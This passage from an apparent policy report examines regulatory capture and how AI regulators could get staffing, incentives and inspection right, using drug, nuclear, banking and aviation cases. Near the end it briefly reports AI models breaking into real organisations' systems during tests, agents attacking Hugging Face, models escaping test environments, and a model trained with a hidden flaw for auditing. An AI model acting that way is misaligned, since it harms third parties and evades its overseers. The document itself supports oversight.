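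Rishi Sunak founded the British institute as prime minister, left office in July 2024 and became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The British appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office.

None of these moves shows that anyone did a company a favour. Kelly's institute tested models by agreement with developers and had no power to stop a release, so its staff could do less for a future employer than staff at a licensing agency could. If Congress gives evaluators that power, it should at the same time set rules on the jobs they can take after they leave.

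### Cooling-off periods after leaving

The American ban on former officials contacting their old agency would suit AI evaluators poorly. It lets a former official advise his new employer behind the scenes, and a developer might want that advice from someone who knows how the government tests models. The ban also applies only above a salary threshold, so evaluators could escape it by keeping their pay below that level. A rule for AI should therefore depend on which developers an official has examined, whatever his salary.

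A ban on working for any developer would be more effective, but the regulator would lose much more expertise. Suppose an evaluator serves three years and then has to wait a year before taking a 1-million-dollar job at a developer. If he can earn 300,000 dollars elsewhere in the meantime, the ban costs him 700,000 dollars, or about 233,000 for each year of service. Many good candidates would refuse the job for that reason. The government could compensate them, which would cost 14 million dollars a year if 20 evaluators left each year.

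Researchers disagree about how many people such rules deter. Fisman and colleagues compared American states that adopted the rules at different times. The rules cut the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within two years by 5.4 percentage points, from 9.4 per cent. But they reduced the number of new candidates for state legislatures by about 15 per cent, with the biggest declines among independents and moderates.

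Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate much smaller effects for federal employees. In their model, extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing the ban would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* reports an increase of almost 3 per cent. These averages include many people who will never receive a lucrative offer from industry. Most good AI evaluators could get one, so a broad ban would probably deter a larger share of them from joining.

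A narrower rule would bar evaluators, for a year or two, from joining developers whose models they had recently examined. Evaluators would then have little reason to please the firms they were examining, but could still work for those firms' competitors. The loss of expertise would be modest if each evaluator worked on one or two developers at a time, and much larger if everyone examined all five.

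In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) found in a theoretical model that making regulators' later jobs in industry depend on what they reported is usually better than banning such jobs outright. For example, an evaluator who cleared an AI model might have to wait longer to join industry than one who found a serious fault. This would keep more careers open than a ban, but evaluators who wanted to leave soon would have a reason to exaggerate faults.

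### Recusal and divestment for people arriving from industry

People who join the regulator from a developer should not judge that developer's models at first. The findings on SEC accountants suggest a wait of at least three years, and perhaps five. The SEC seems to keep new staff away from their old firms' clients for only about a year. Reviewers had a 3 per cent chance of being assigned one of those clients in their first year and a 25 per cent chance in their second.

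An AI regulator would lose relatively little from recusal. If it had 100 evaluators, 20 from each of five developers, it would still have 80 to examine any one company. It would go without the judgement of the people who knew that company's systems best, but they could still explain to colleagues how the systems worked. AI changes so quickly that much of their inside knowledge would be out of date after three years anyway.

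New staff may also own shares in their old employer. An evaluator with a $5 million stake would lose $500,000 if his finding cut the company's value by 10 per cent. He should have to sell the stake before he starts, along with any large holdings in rival developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, because the same finding could affect their shares. A blind trust, which someone else manages, would not help until the trustee had sold the shares, because the evaluator would know what he had put in it.

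Politicians can have the same conflict of interest. In November 2026 the Revolving Door Project pointed to widespread holdings of Nvidia shares in Washington and called for a ban on individual stock ownership by lawmakers, senior executive branch officials and federal judges. The main drawback of requiring evaluators to divest is that some of the most experienced people would turn the job down, especially if their shares were rising quickly or were hard to sell. The government could lose fewer of them by giving recruits several months to sell and keeping them off related cases until they had.

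### Secondments and caps on industry staff

In a secondment, a developer lends an engineer to the regulator for a year or two and then takes him back. This gives the regulator up-to-date knowledge cheaply, but the engineer knows who his next boss will be and leaves before his old loyalties fade. Having him write rules instead of judging models would not remove the problem. McCombs School of Business describes tax specialists from the big accounting firms who joined the US Treasury, helped draft rules that benefited their former clients, and then returned to their firms for promotions and higher pay.

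Seconded engineers should therefore build testing tools and give written advice that others can challenge, but they should not vote on standards or releases. The regulator would then lose some of the most up-to-date technical judgement in its hardest decisions.

A cap on the share of staff from industry, one of the safeguards Ball suggests for private regulators, would deprive a regulator of the most expertise. Suppose a regulator needs 100 evaluators and can find only 40 qualified people outside the industry. If at most 30 per cent of staff may come from industry, those 40 must make up at least 70 per cent of the total, so the regulator can employ only 57 people. A cap makes more sense for the board or panel that makes the final decision, because it needs fewer people and can rely on the technical staff for details.

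### Pay and careers outside the companies

Higher pay does not exclude anyone, but a small raise would not outweigh the prospect of a job in industry. Many of the federal regulators that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied gave up 7.4 per cent of their pay to keep their industry options open, so those options were probably worth at least that much to them. The million-dollar salaries that Thomas proposes for an industry-funded body would narrow the gap with industry pay far more than any likely civil service raise. They would not prevent cultural capture, because a well-paid evaluator may still admire the people whose work he examines.

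Regulators also need to keep recruits from industry long enough for their loyalty to former employers to fade. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of people who started at a bank regulator in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. The best-educated staff left soonest. An AI regulator with similar turnover would lose many recruits from industry just as they became more willing to question their former employers.

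Evaluators depend less on developers if they can build good careers elsewhere. Governments could fund senior research posts inside the regulator, university jobs with enough computing power to study frontier models, and exchanges with evaluation institutes in other countries. Wei and colleagues recommend more career opportunities outside industry and better access to computing for academics, though their aim is to stop companies from capturing academic research. These measures would increase the supply of experts, but training enough people would take years. Jobs at private testing companies would help less, because those companies might have the developers as clients.

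## What a regulator's own staff are rewarded for

An official who never wants a job in industry still has a career to protect inside the regulator. His superiors, the legislature and the press can judge him only on what they notice, and they are far more likely to notice if he approves a product that kills people than if he refuses one that would have saved them. The victims of a bad approval can be identified and his signature is on the decision, while people who die without a refused product seldom learn that it could have helped them.

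### Blame for approving and blame for refusing

Suppose a new medicine would save 200 lives, but has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would kill 500 people. The defect would cause 50 deaths on average, so approval would save 150 lives overall and the public should want it. Suppose also that the official who decides receives one unit of blame for each death that people trace to his decision. They trace every death from a defective medicine to him, but only 2 per cent of the deaths that follow a refusal. Approval brings him 50 units of blame on average and refusal brings him 4, so he refuses. He would approve the medicine only if people traced more than a quarter of the deaths from refusal to him.

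Henry Miller, who led the FDA's review of the first genetically engineered insulin, later said that his superior agreed in 1982 that the evidence was good enough, but did not want to sign after only five months of review because a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong. In 1962, President Kennedy had given a medal to Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who held up thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. She deserved it, but reviewers do not get presidential medals for approving a good medicine six months early.

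Refusals do attract blame when the people they hurt are organised. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to protest against slow approvals, and the agency soon sped up its handling of drugs for deadly diseases. An AI developer would be in a stronger position than those activists, because it would know immediately when an official blocked its model and could complain to the president, its customers and the press. Some harms from an approved model would be hard to trace to it, since criminals who use a model to write malicious code seldom reveal which one they used. An official who wanted to avoid blame might therefore approve models too easily, at least until a disaster with an obvious cause made everyone more cautious.

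### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Legislatures often respond to slow officials by setting deadlines, which make delay visible. The FDA's user fees came with deadlines for reviewing drugs. In 1997, Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months and kept the one for priority drugs at 6 months, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effect in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, using approval times from 1950 to 2004 for drugs with new active ingredients. Once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks before them. Drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had a 14 per cent chance of a later safety problem, compared with 3 per cent for other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon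 Before Deadlines*. The problems included withdrawals from the market and new "black box" warnings, the strongest the FDA requires on a label.

The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers released a revised analysis in July. The link remained, but the rate for the other drugs rose from 3 to 5 per cent. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out four or five black-box warnings, and said the FDA had missed many as well. A larger study he published with other colleagues in 2012 found the same pattern.

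Haste is probably part of the explanation. Difficult applications take longer, so the drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier to begin with. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, and their applications ought to have been harder still. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn recommended relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines", as Psychiatric Times reported.

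The 30-day review that Hassabis proposes for AI models would put evaluators under similar pressure. The pressure would be worse if a developer could release its model after 30 days without a decision. A law could instead let evaluators extend the review once if they explained in writing what they still needed to find out.

### Over-caution in British nuclear regulation

Britain has not completed a new reactor since 1995. In 2025 the government asked John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the Office of Fair Trading, to review how it regulates nuclear projects. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) blames much of the cost and delay on a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". Officials protect themselves with elaborate procedures, and if the result is poor they can say they followed the process well. Fingleton considers Britain's nuclear safety record excellent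 and says he does not want to weaken it.

One of his main examples is the radiation target used by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the main safety regulator, which is 0.02 millisieverts a year for people living near a nuclear site. British policy treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that each sievert adds a 5 per cent chance of a fatal cancer, and that the risk shrinks in proportion at lower doses. Dividing one in a million by 5 per cent gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts. The legal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds 0.08.

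The target is meant only to show inspectors when to stop asking for improvements, but Fingleton found that both firms and inspectors treat it as a goal. Officials lowered the dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although their estimates of the risk had hardly changed, so firms that did better than required had in effect raised the standard for everyone.

Firms seldom argue with regulators, because they expect a dispute to cost more than giving in. The developers of one reactor design added expensive air filters that cut emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Another firm decided against modular construction because it thought the regulator would dislike it, but the regulator told Fingleton's team that nobody had asked. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue over earthquake protection for a new building, and saved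 about £94 million and nine months.

Fingleton kept the submissions behind his case studies private so that people would speak openly, which makes the case studies hard for outsiders to check. Many of the cases also concern costs to firms that would gain from lighter regulation. But an independent study of the ONR's culture supports him. It found that the ONR said it was open-minded and fair, while its staff acted on other values, including protecting its reputation, following process and avoiding risk.

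Fingleton wants ministers to decide how much nuclear risk is tolerable and publish that level. Inspectors who demanded no further reduction in risk would then face less blame if something went wrong, because they could point to the published level. The ONR and the Environment Agency would also have people from outside each team challenge over-cautious decisions on important projects, and a new five-member commission would settle major disputes between regulators. These last two ideas could replace a bias towards caution with a bias towards leniency. The challengers would not have to look for lax decisions, and the commission would have a secondary duty to promote speed and low costs, which is a mild form of dual mandate.

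The government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027. In *Building our nuclear nation* (UK Government, 2026), ministers said they would let the ONR take account of economic growth, climate and national security. They also asked an expert panel to define tolerable risk without changing the legal dose limits, and made better pay for specialist regulators depend on changes in the regulators' culture. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

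The ONR has revised its guidance to make firms' safety documents clearer and more proportionate, and has set up a group to resolve disagreements between regulators earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). It also created a forum where it meets the industry's chief executives. In November the forum sent ministers a reply on culture, the first from industry and regulators together, according to nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026). Asking firms where the ONR wastes their time is sensible. But inspectors who plan their own culture with the firms they inspect may start to see themselves as part of the same group, which is how Kwak thinks cultural capture begins.

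Critics have mostly attacked the review's evidence on nature. The Wildlife Trusts' *Why the Nuclear Regulatory Review is flawed* (2026) disputes a figure of £700 million for fish deterrents at the Hinkley Point C power station and puts the cost at £50 million, about 0.1 per cent of the project's estimated budget. Fingleton's review used the developer's analysis to state that the deterrent would save only 0.08 salmon, 0.02 trout and 6 lampreys a year. The Wildlife Trusts cite a later analysis for the Environment Agency, which estimated that the plant would kill 4.6 million adult fish a year. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the later one covers all species and counts fish killed by the plant rather than fish saved by the deterrent.

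CIEEM's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* adds that Fingleton's taskforce included no environmental scientists. The government later dropped the plan to overhaul the rules on protected habitats, according to Hampshire & Isle of Wight Wildlife Trust's *From false choices to real risk*. The criticisms seriously weaken the case for the review's environmental proposals, but they have little to do with how inspectors respond to blame.

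### Bank examiners who knew and did not act

Bank examiners have often made the opposite mistake. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its examiners had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found that they deferred to the banks and to their own superiors. They were afraid to speak up and weakened their conclusions until everyone could agree. One person told him they had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people who were willing to disagree and making it safe for them to do so.

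Beim relied on interviews with people who already knew how the crisis had ended, so hindsight may have affected their memories. But Carmen Segarra secretly recorded meetings at the New York Fed, where she was an examiner, in 2011 and 2012, and in some of them her colleagues were still reluctant to press Goldman Sachs over a deal they had doubts about.

The Federal Reserve made a similar mistake with Silicon Valley Bank, which tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew 42 billion dollars, and the bank failed the next day. In a review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) admitted that its supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings,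 about three times as many as similar banks had.

| Date | What the supervisors did |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Moved the bank to the team for larger banks |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on its ability to meet withdrawals, but kept its liquidity rating satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Issued findings on its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded its governance and began drafting an agreement requiring it to fix the problems |
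| November 2022 | Issued a finding on how it modelled interest-rate risk, a weakness examiners had seen since 2020 |
| March 2023 | Were still working on the agreement, after more than seven months, when the bank failed |

Supervisors kept collecting evidence and seeking agreement among themselves while Silicon Valley Bank's problems grew. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review of the failure and put part of the blame on his predecessor's policies. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, highlights his conclusion that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision". Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before acting.

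Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles, disputed this conclusion. Barr had an interest in it, since he had been in charge for the bank's last eight months. There was no written policy that examiners should hold back, so the evidence for a change in culture comes mainly from interviews and is easier to dispute than the dates.

Drug reviewers and bank examiners probably want to avoid blame about equally, but waiting has different effects in the two jobs. A new drug stays off the market until someone approves it, so a nervous reviewer is safest waiting. A bank stays open until someone acts against it. An examiner who downgrades a bank that looks healthy can expect complaints at once, while one who waits will face criticism only if the bank fails, and may have changed jobs by then. A timid AI official would likewise delay models under a licensing law and let them run under a law that relies on stop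 orders.

Automatic rules can make inaction harder. In 1991 Congress required bank supervisors to act once a bank's capital fell below certain levels. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed well above those levels until it failed, so the rule never applied. An AI law could instead base its trigger on the regulator's findings. For example, if a developer had not fixed a serious fault within 60 days, the regulator would have to restrict the model unless a named official signed a written decision to wait. Officials might then avoid calling faults serious, so a second team would need to check their ratings.

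### American bank supervision since 2025

Since 2025 American bank supervisors have moved towards issuing fewer findings. Michelle Bowman replaced Barr as the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025. In November the Fed published new principles in which it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not let procedure and paperwork distract them. The Fed also planned to cut the staff of its supervision division in Washington by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026, and changed its ratings so that a large bank with one deficient score could still count as well managed. In October 2025 the FDIC and the Comptroller's office proposed to reserve most formal findings for problems that could materially harm a bank's finances.

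The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is a good argument for Bowman's side. The bank's examiners issued many findings about process but none about its interest-rate models until four months before it failed. If they had written fewer findings, they might have concentrated on the one that mattered most.

The new rules may also recreate the pressure that the Fed's staff described in 2023. An examiner who must show material harm to a bank's finances may have to wait until the harm is close, even though a bad process is often the earliest warning. The staff cuts make this more worrying, because a smaller team will find it harder to build a case quickly. Having examiners issue fewer findings but requiring them to act on each one sooner could address both sides' concerns. The Fed has done much more to reduce the number of findings than to speed up action on them.

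### Formal dissent channels

A dissent channel gives staff an official way to object without going to the press. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets any employee file a "differing professional opinion", which a panel must review. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used it to argue that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed that they could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel considered his case in detail and rejected it. In 2016 seven of the commission's engineers went outside the channel and petitioned the commission as private citizens, because they thought the commission was too slow to act on an electrical flaw affecting nearly every American reactor.

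Dissent can leave a useful record even when it fails. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a rare muscle disease, against the advice of the agency's own reviewers. One of them, Ellis Unger, appealed to the commissioner, who upheld Woodcock's decision. The FDA published the memos from both sides, so doctors and insurers could see how thin the evidence was. Dissenters seem to have more influence when outsiders can read what they wrote. An AI regulator could publish dissents after removing dangerous details, and let each dissenter decide whether to be named.

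### Named decision owners and published reasons

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies and the bodies that oversee them name a person responsible for each important decision. That person would have to record the evidence, any objections and their reasons before anyone acted on the decision. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary that left out the names of objectors. If things went badly wrong, reviewers would check whether the person had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, so a reasonable decision with a bad outcome would not end their career.

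A regulator should judge its staff's decisions separately from their outcomes. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing heart surgeons' death rates in the early 1990s, the economist David Dranove and colleagues found that surgeons operated more on healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. An official at an AI regulator would have a similar reason to avoid difficult cases if the public knew only how many of his approvals had gone wrong.

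Putting officials' names only on approvals would worsen the bias towards refusal. The official who refused the medicine in the earlier example should also have to sign an estimate that 200 people would die without it. If his signature led people to trace 30 per cent of those deaths to him, he would get 60 units of blame for refusing, more than the 50 for approving.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also looked at fifty older safeguards, such as referees in sport and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. They found that almost every one began as a single simple rule. This is a good argument for starting small, but it does not show how much each safeguard improved decisions. Keeping records can also become a formality. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, suggests that decision makers write down in their own words what they understand about a system and its risks, so that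 others can challenge it. That would be harder to fake than a signature on a long report, though the idea is still at an early stage.

Publishing the reasons for decisions has a better record. When the FDA refuses a drug, the company usually announces the refusal itself. FDA researchers reported in 2015 that companies' press releases left out about 85 per cent of the problems listed in the agency's refusal letters. In 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters, which gives reviewers a public defence when a company complains. Bank supervisors keep their findings secret because publishing them could start a run, so nobody outside could ask why Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings. An AI regulator doesn't face that risk, and could publish the number and age of its unresolved findings for each developer without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

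### Separate accident investigators

A regulator that investigates an accident may find that its own decisions contributed to it. The United States avoids this conflict in aviation by having the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate crashes while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. The NTSB can't impose rules, but the department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. The NTSB says that recipients have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. Claimants can't use its official reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hold back information.

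A separate investigator can expose a regulator's mistakes but cannot make it act in time. The NTSB has often criticised the FAA. After a fire in the hold of a ValuJet aircraft killed 110 people in 1996, the NTSB partly blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression there. The NTSB had recommended these after a similar fire in 1988, but the FAA had decided they were not worth the cost. When an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB found 85 earlier near misses there in data that the FAA had.

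Barr's review of his own agency was unusually frank, but people who disliked its conclusions could dismiss it as an attack on his predecessor. A separate investigator's review would have been harder to dismiss. An investigator of AI incidents would also have plenty to study before any catastrophe. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until July. An investigator with a right to see such records could ask whether the regulator had known about these incidents.

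### Rotating examiners

Moving examiners between firms limits the loyalties they form and gives each new examiner a chance to question what the last one accepted. The Comptroller's office moves its lead examiners at large banks after about five years. Rotation has had mixed results elsewhere. Japan's nuclear officials changed posts so often that few became experts. The Fed gave Silicon Valley Bank a new team just as the bank was growing fastest, and the team took about eighteen months, until August 2022, to issue its first full ratings.

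A newcomer also finds it easier to report an old problem, because he did not approve it. An AI regulator could keep this advantage by replacing a third of each team every year. Each person would then stay for three years, and most of the team would always know the developer's systems.

### Scoring officials' past judgements

Regulators rarely check how good their staff's judgements were. The US government's intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 that scored thousands of people on their predictions about world events. Some forecasters did consistently better than others, and a short course in probability made people more accurate.

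The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where a lower score is better. Suppose an evaluator estimates the chance that a second team will find a serious fault in each of 20 AI models, and the team finds such a fault in two. If the evaluator said 10 per cent every time, his score is (18 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) ÷ 20 = 0.09. An evaluator who always said 90 per cent scores 0.73, while one who always said zero scores 0.10, almost as good as the first. With so few cases and so few faults, the score is much better at detecting false alarms than complacency.

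A further problem is that when officials block a product, nobody learns how it would have performed in use. A regulator can get round both problems by planting faults and checking whether its staff find them. In 2015 American investigators reported that undercover testers had carried banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure that had not shown up in the screeners' ordinary records. The method can also work for AI. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden flaw and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. An AI regulator could mix models like this with sound ones and promote the evaluators who were best at telling them apart.

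## How a regulator can know what the firms know

Officials who want to decide well can act only on what they know, and a frontier developer knows far more about its models than any outsider does. Regulators in other industries have faced similar gaps. The US aviation regulator let a manufacturer's engineers do much of the safety checking for it, and the nuclear regulator posted inspectors inside the plants. The British government has hired its own researchers to test AI models.

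### What AI companies tell officials

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts on AI policy from government, universities and civil society. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence policy, by steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and information management, in which a company withholds information from officials or selects what they see, in 9. One example was that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. One expert said that companies like to argue over technical details because they have the best figures, and critics who accept those terms usually lose.

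The interviews are evidence of what informed outsiders worried about, but not of how often companies did these things or whether any policy changed as a result. The researchers chose people partly for convenience, contacted nobody who worked for a developer at the time, and showed each expert a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. The counts also don't show that agenda-setting does more harm than withholding information, because outsiders seldom notice what a company has successfully withheld. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

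American agencies invite public comments on proposed rules and publish the responses. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 government notices about AI and extracted the sources each one cited. For a given length, comments from governments, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses, and those from universities cited about eight times as many research articles.

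This result is evidence against one account of capture, in which firms give officials more technical material than they can check. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviews mentioned anything like that. But a company that withholds what it knows will also cite very little, so the result is compatible with information management. The business category also covers firms of every kind, and frontier developers are a tiny part of it. Tran and colleagues could not tell whether the comments affected any rule, and they note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress.

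Public comments are a reasonable way to collect published research, but they reveal little about an unreleased model. To learn about one, a regulator needs someone with access to the company's internal information.

### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under delegated certification, that person is one of the company's own employees. The FAA, the aviation regulator, has long relied on delegation because aircraft have far more parts and systems than its staff could examine. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The system had seemed to work well, as no American airliner crash had killed more than one person since early 2009.

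About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit that acted for the FAA on the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Boeing's responsibilities came to include MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

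The FAA missed two crucial facts about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. House transportation committee investigators found that four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. It could now move the tail stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and a false reading from a single sensor could trigger it. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but the inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not.

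False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing's representatives had the access and expertise that the FAA lacked, but they reported to a Boeing manager. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Under a law Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act for it and give them advisers they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the engineers can face penalties. Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA may not delegate approval of a novel critical feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

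The reforms did not solve the problem. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it. Nobody died. The FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, admitted that his agency had been "too hands off" and had relied too much on paperwork audits. The FAA sent more inspectors to the factory and capped production. A month after the accident, an expert committee that Congress had ordered reported that Boeing's representatives were still exposed to retaliation. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed one of the representatives to approve an aircraft the representative had judged noncompliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

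That same month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, in alternate weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. This is a sensible way to restore delegation, because the FAA can compare Boeing's certifications with its own, much as Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal bank examiners.

An AI regulator has less reason to delegate than the FAA, which justifies delegation by its volume of work, because there are only about five frontier developers. The safety officers in Thomas's plan would be in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, even with a licence from his self-regulatory organisation. If a regulator does let developers run some of its tests, it should require a new report whenever a developer makes a model more powerful after the first report, and make sure the new report reaches every official whose decision depends on it.

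### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC began posting resident inspectors at some plants in 1978 and extended the practice to every plant after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. Most sites have at least two full-time inspectors. The operator must give them an office and the same immediate access as its own employees, and may not warn staff that an inspector is on the way. Residents can therefore see how people behave on an ordinary day, which a visiting auditor seldom can.

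To keep resident inspectors from growing too close to the operator, the NRC limits them to seven years at one site and occasionally sends them to inspect other plants. It also bars them from owning shares in the companies they oversee.

Even so, inspectors on site can miss a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the 1977 near miss happened, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. NRC inspectors had known that acid deposits and rust were clogging filters in the building, but they did not connect these signs with the lid. The NRC's own review partly blamed poor training in this kind of corrosion and a failure to follow up earlier warnings.

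Nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents resident inspectors have prevented, because every plant got them at about the same time and the industry made many other changes after Three Mile Island. But the record does support pairing them with specialists. An evaluator who works inside an AI company may notice that engineers keep restarting a test environment, but may need a computer security expert to recognise that a model has been escaping from it.

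### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has concentrated on hiring specialists. Its AI Security Institute belongs to a government department and tests models for dangerous capabilities, but it cannot license or block them. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It offered senior researchers up to about £145,000, which is generous for the civil service but far below what developers pay. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

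The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's permission because anyone can download them. Its staff tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way and found that their cyber capabilities matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The institute needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased closed model. Leading developers agreed in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute that access. Cooperation later improved, and by the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. It has signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. Closer cooperation helps the staff learn more, but they could lose that cooperation if they publish an unwelcome finding.

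British politicians have begun to question this dependence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The October spending package also created a separate laboratory for biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. If an institute that judges models came to depend on such credits, developers would control its tools as well as its access.

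A law could combine the strengths of the British and nuclear approaches by giving skilled staff a permanent right of entry, as the SAFE AI Act would do for its evaluators. It could also require developers to report incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that each developer write down before release why its model does not threaten national security. The developer would then have 24 hours to report anything that weakened that argument. Officials could investigate, with access to the model, and order every relevant developer to fix similar weaknesses.

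Ortega's plan covers only models already in public use, so it would have to be extended to internal testing to cover an attack like the one in July. Even then, it would miss any incident the developer did not notice, as OpenAI says happened in July. Reporting is a useful supplement to inspection but cannot replace it.

### How many staff a regulator needs

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared who does the auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aircraft, medical software and nuclear plant cybersecurity. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where a failure could hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, claims were expensive to check and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market. Private bodies did most of the testing of radio devices, which are numerous and fairly harmless.

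Frontier AI probably belongs near the aviation and nuclear end of this range. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, including tests of a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check company governance, most security measures and performance on standard benchmarks.

To estimate how many people this would take, they counted the audit staff at American regulators and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with 25 billion dollars in revenue:

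| What the regulator checks | Audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |

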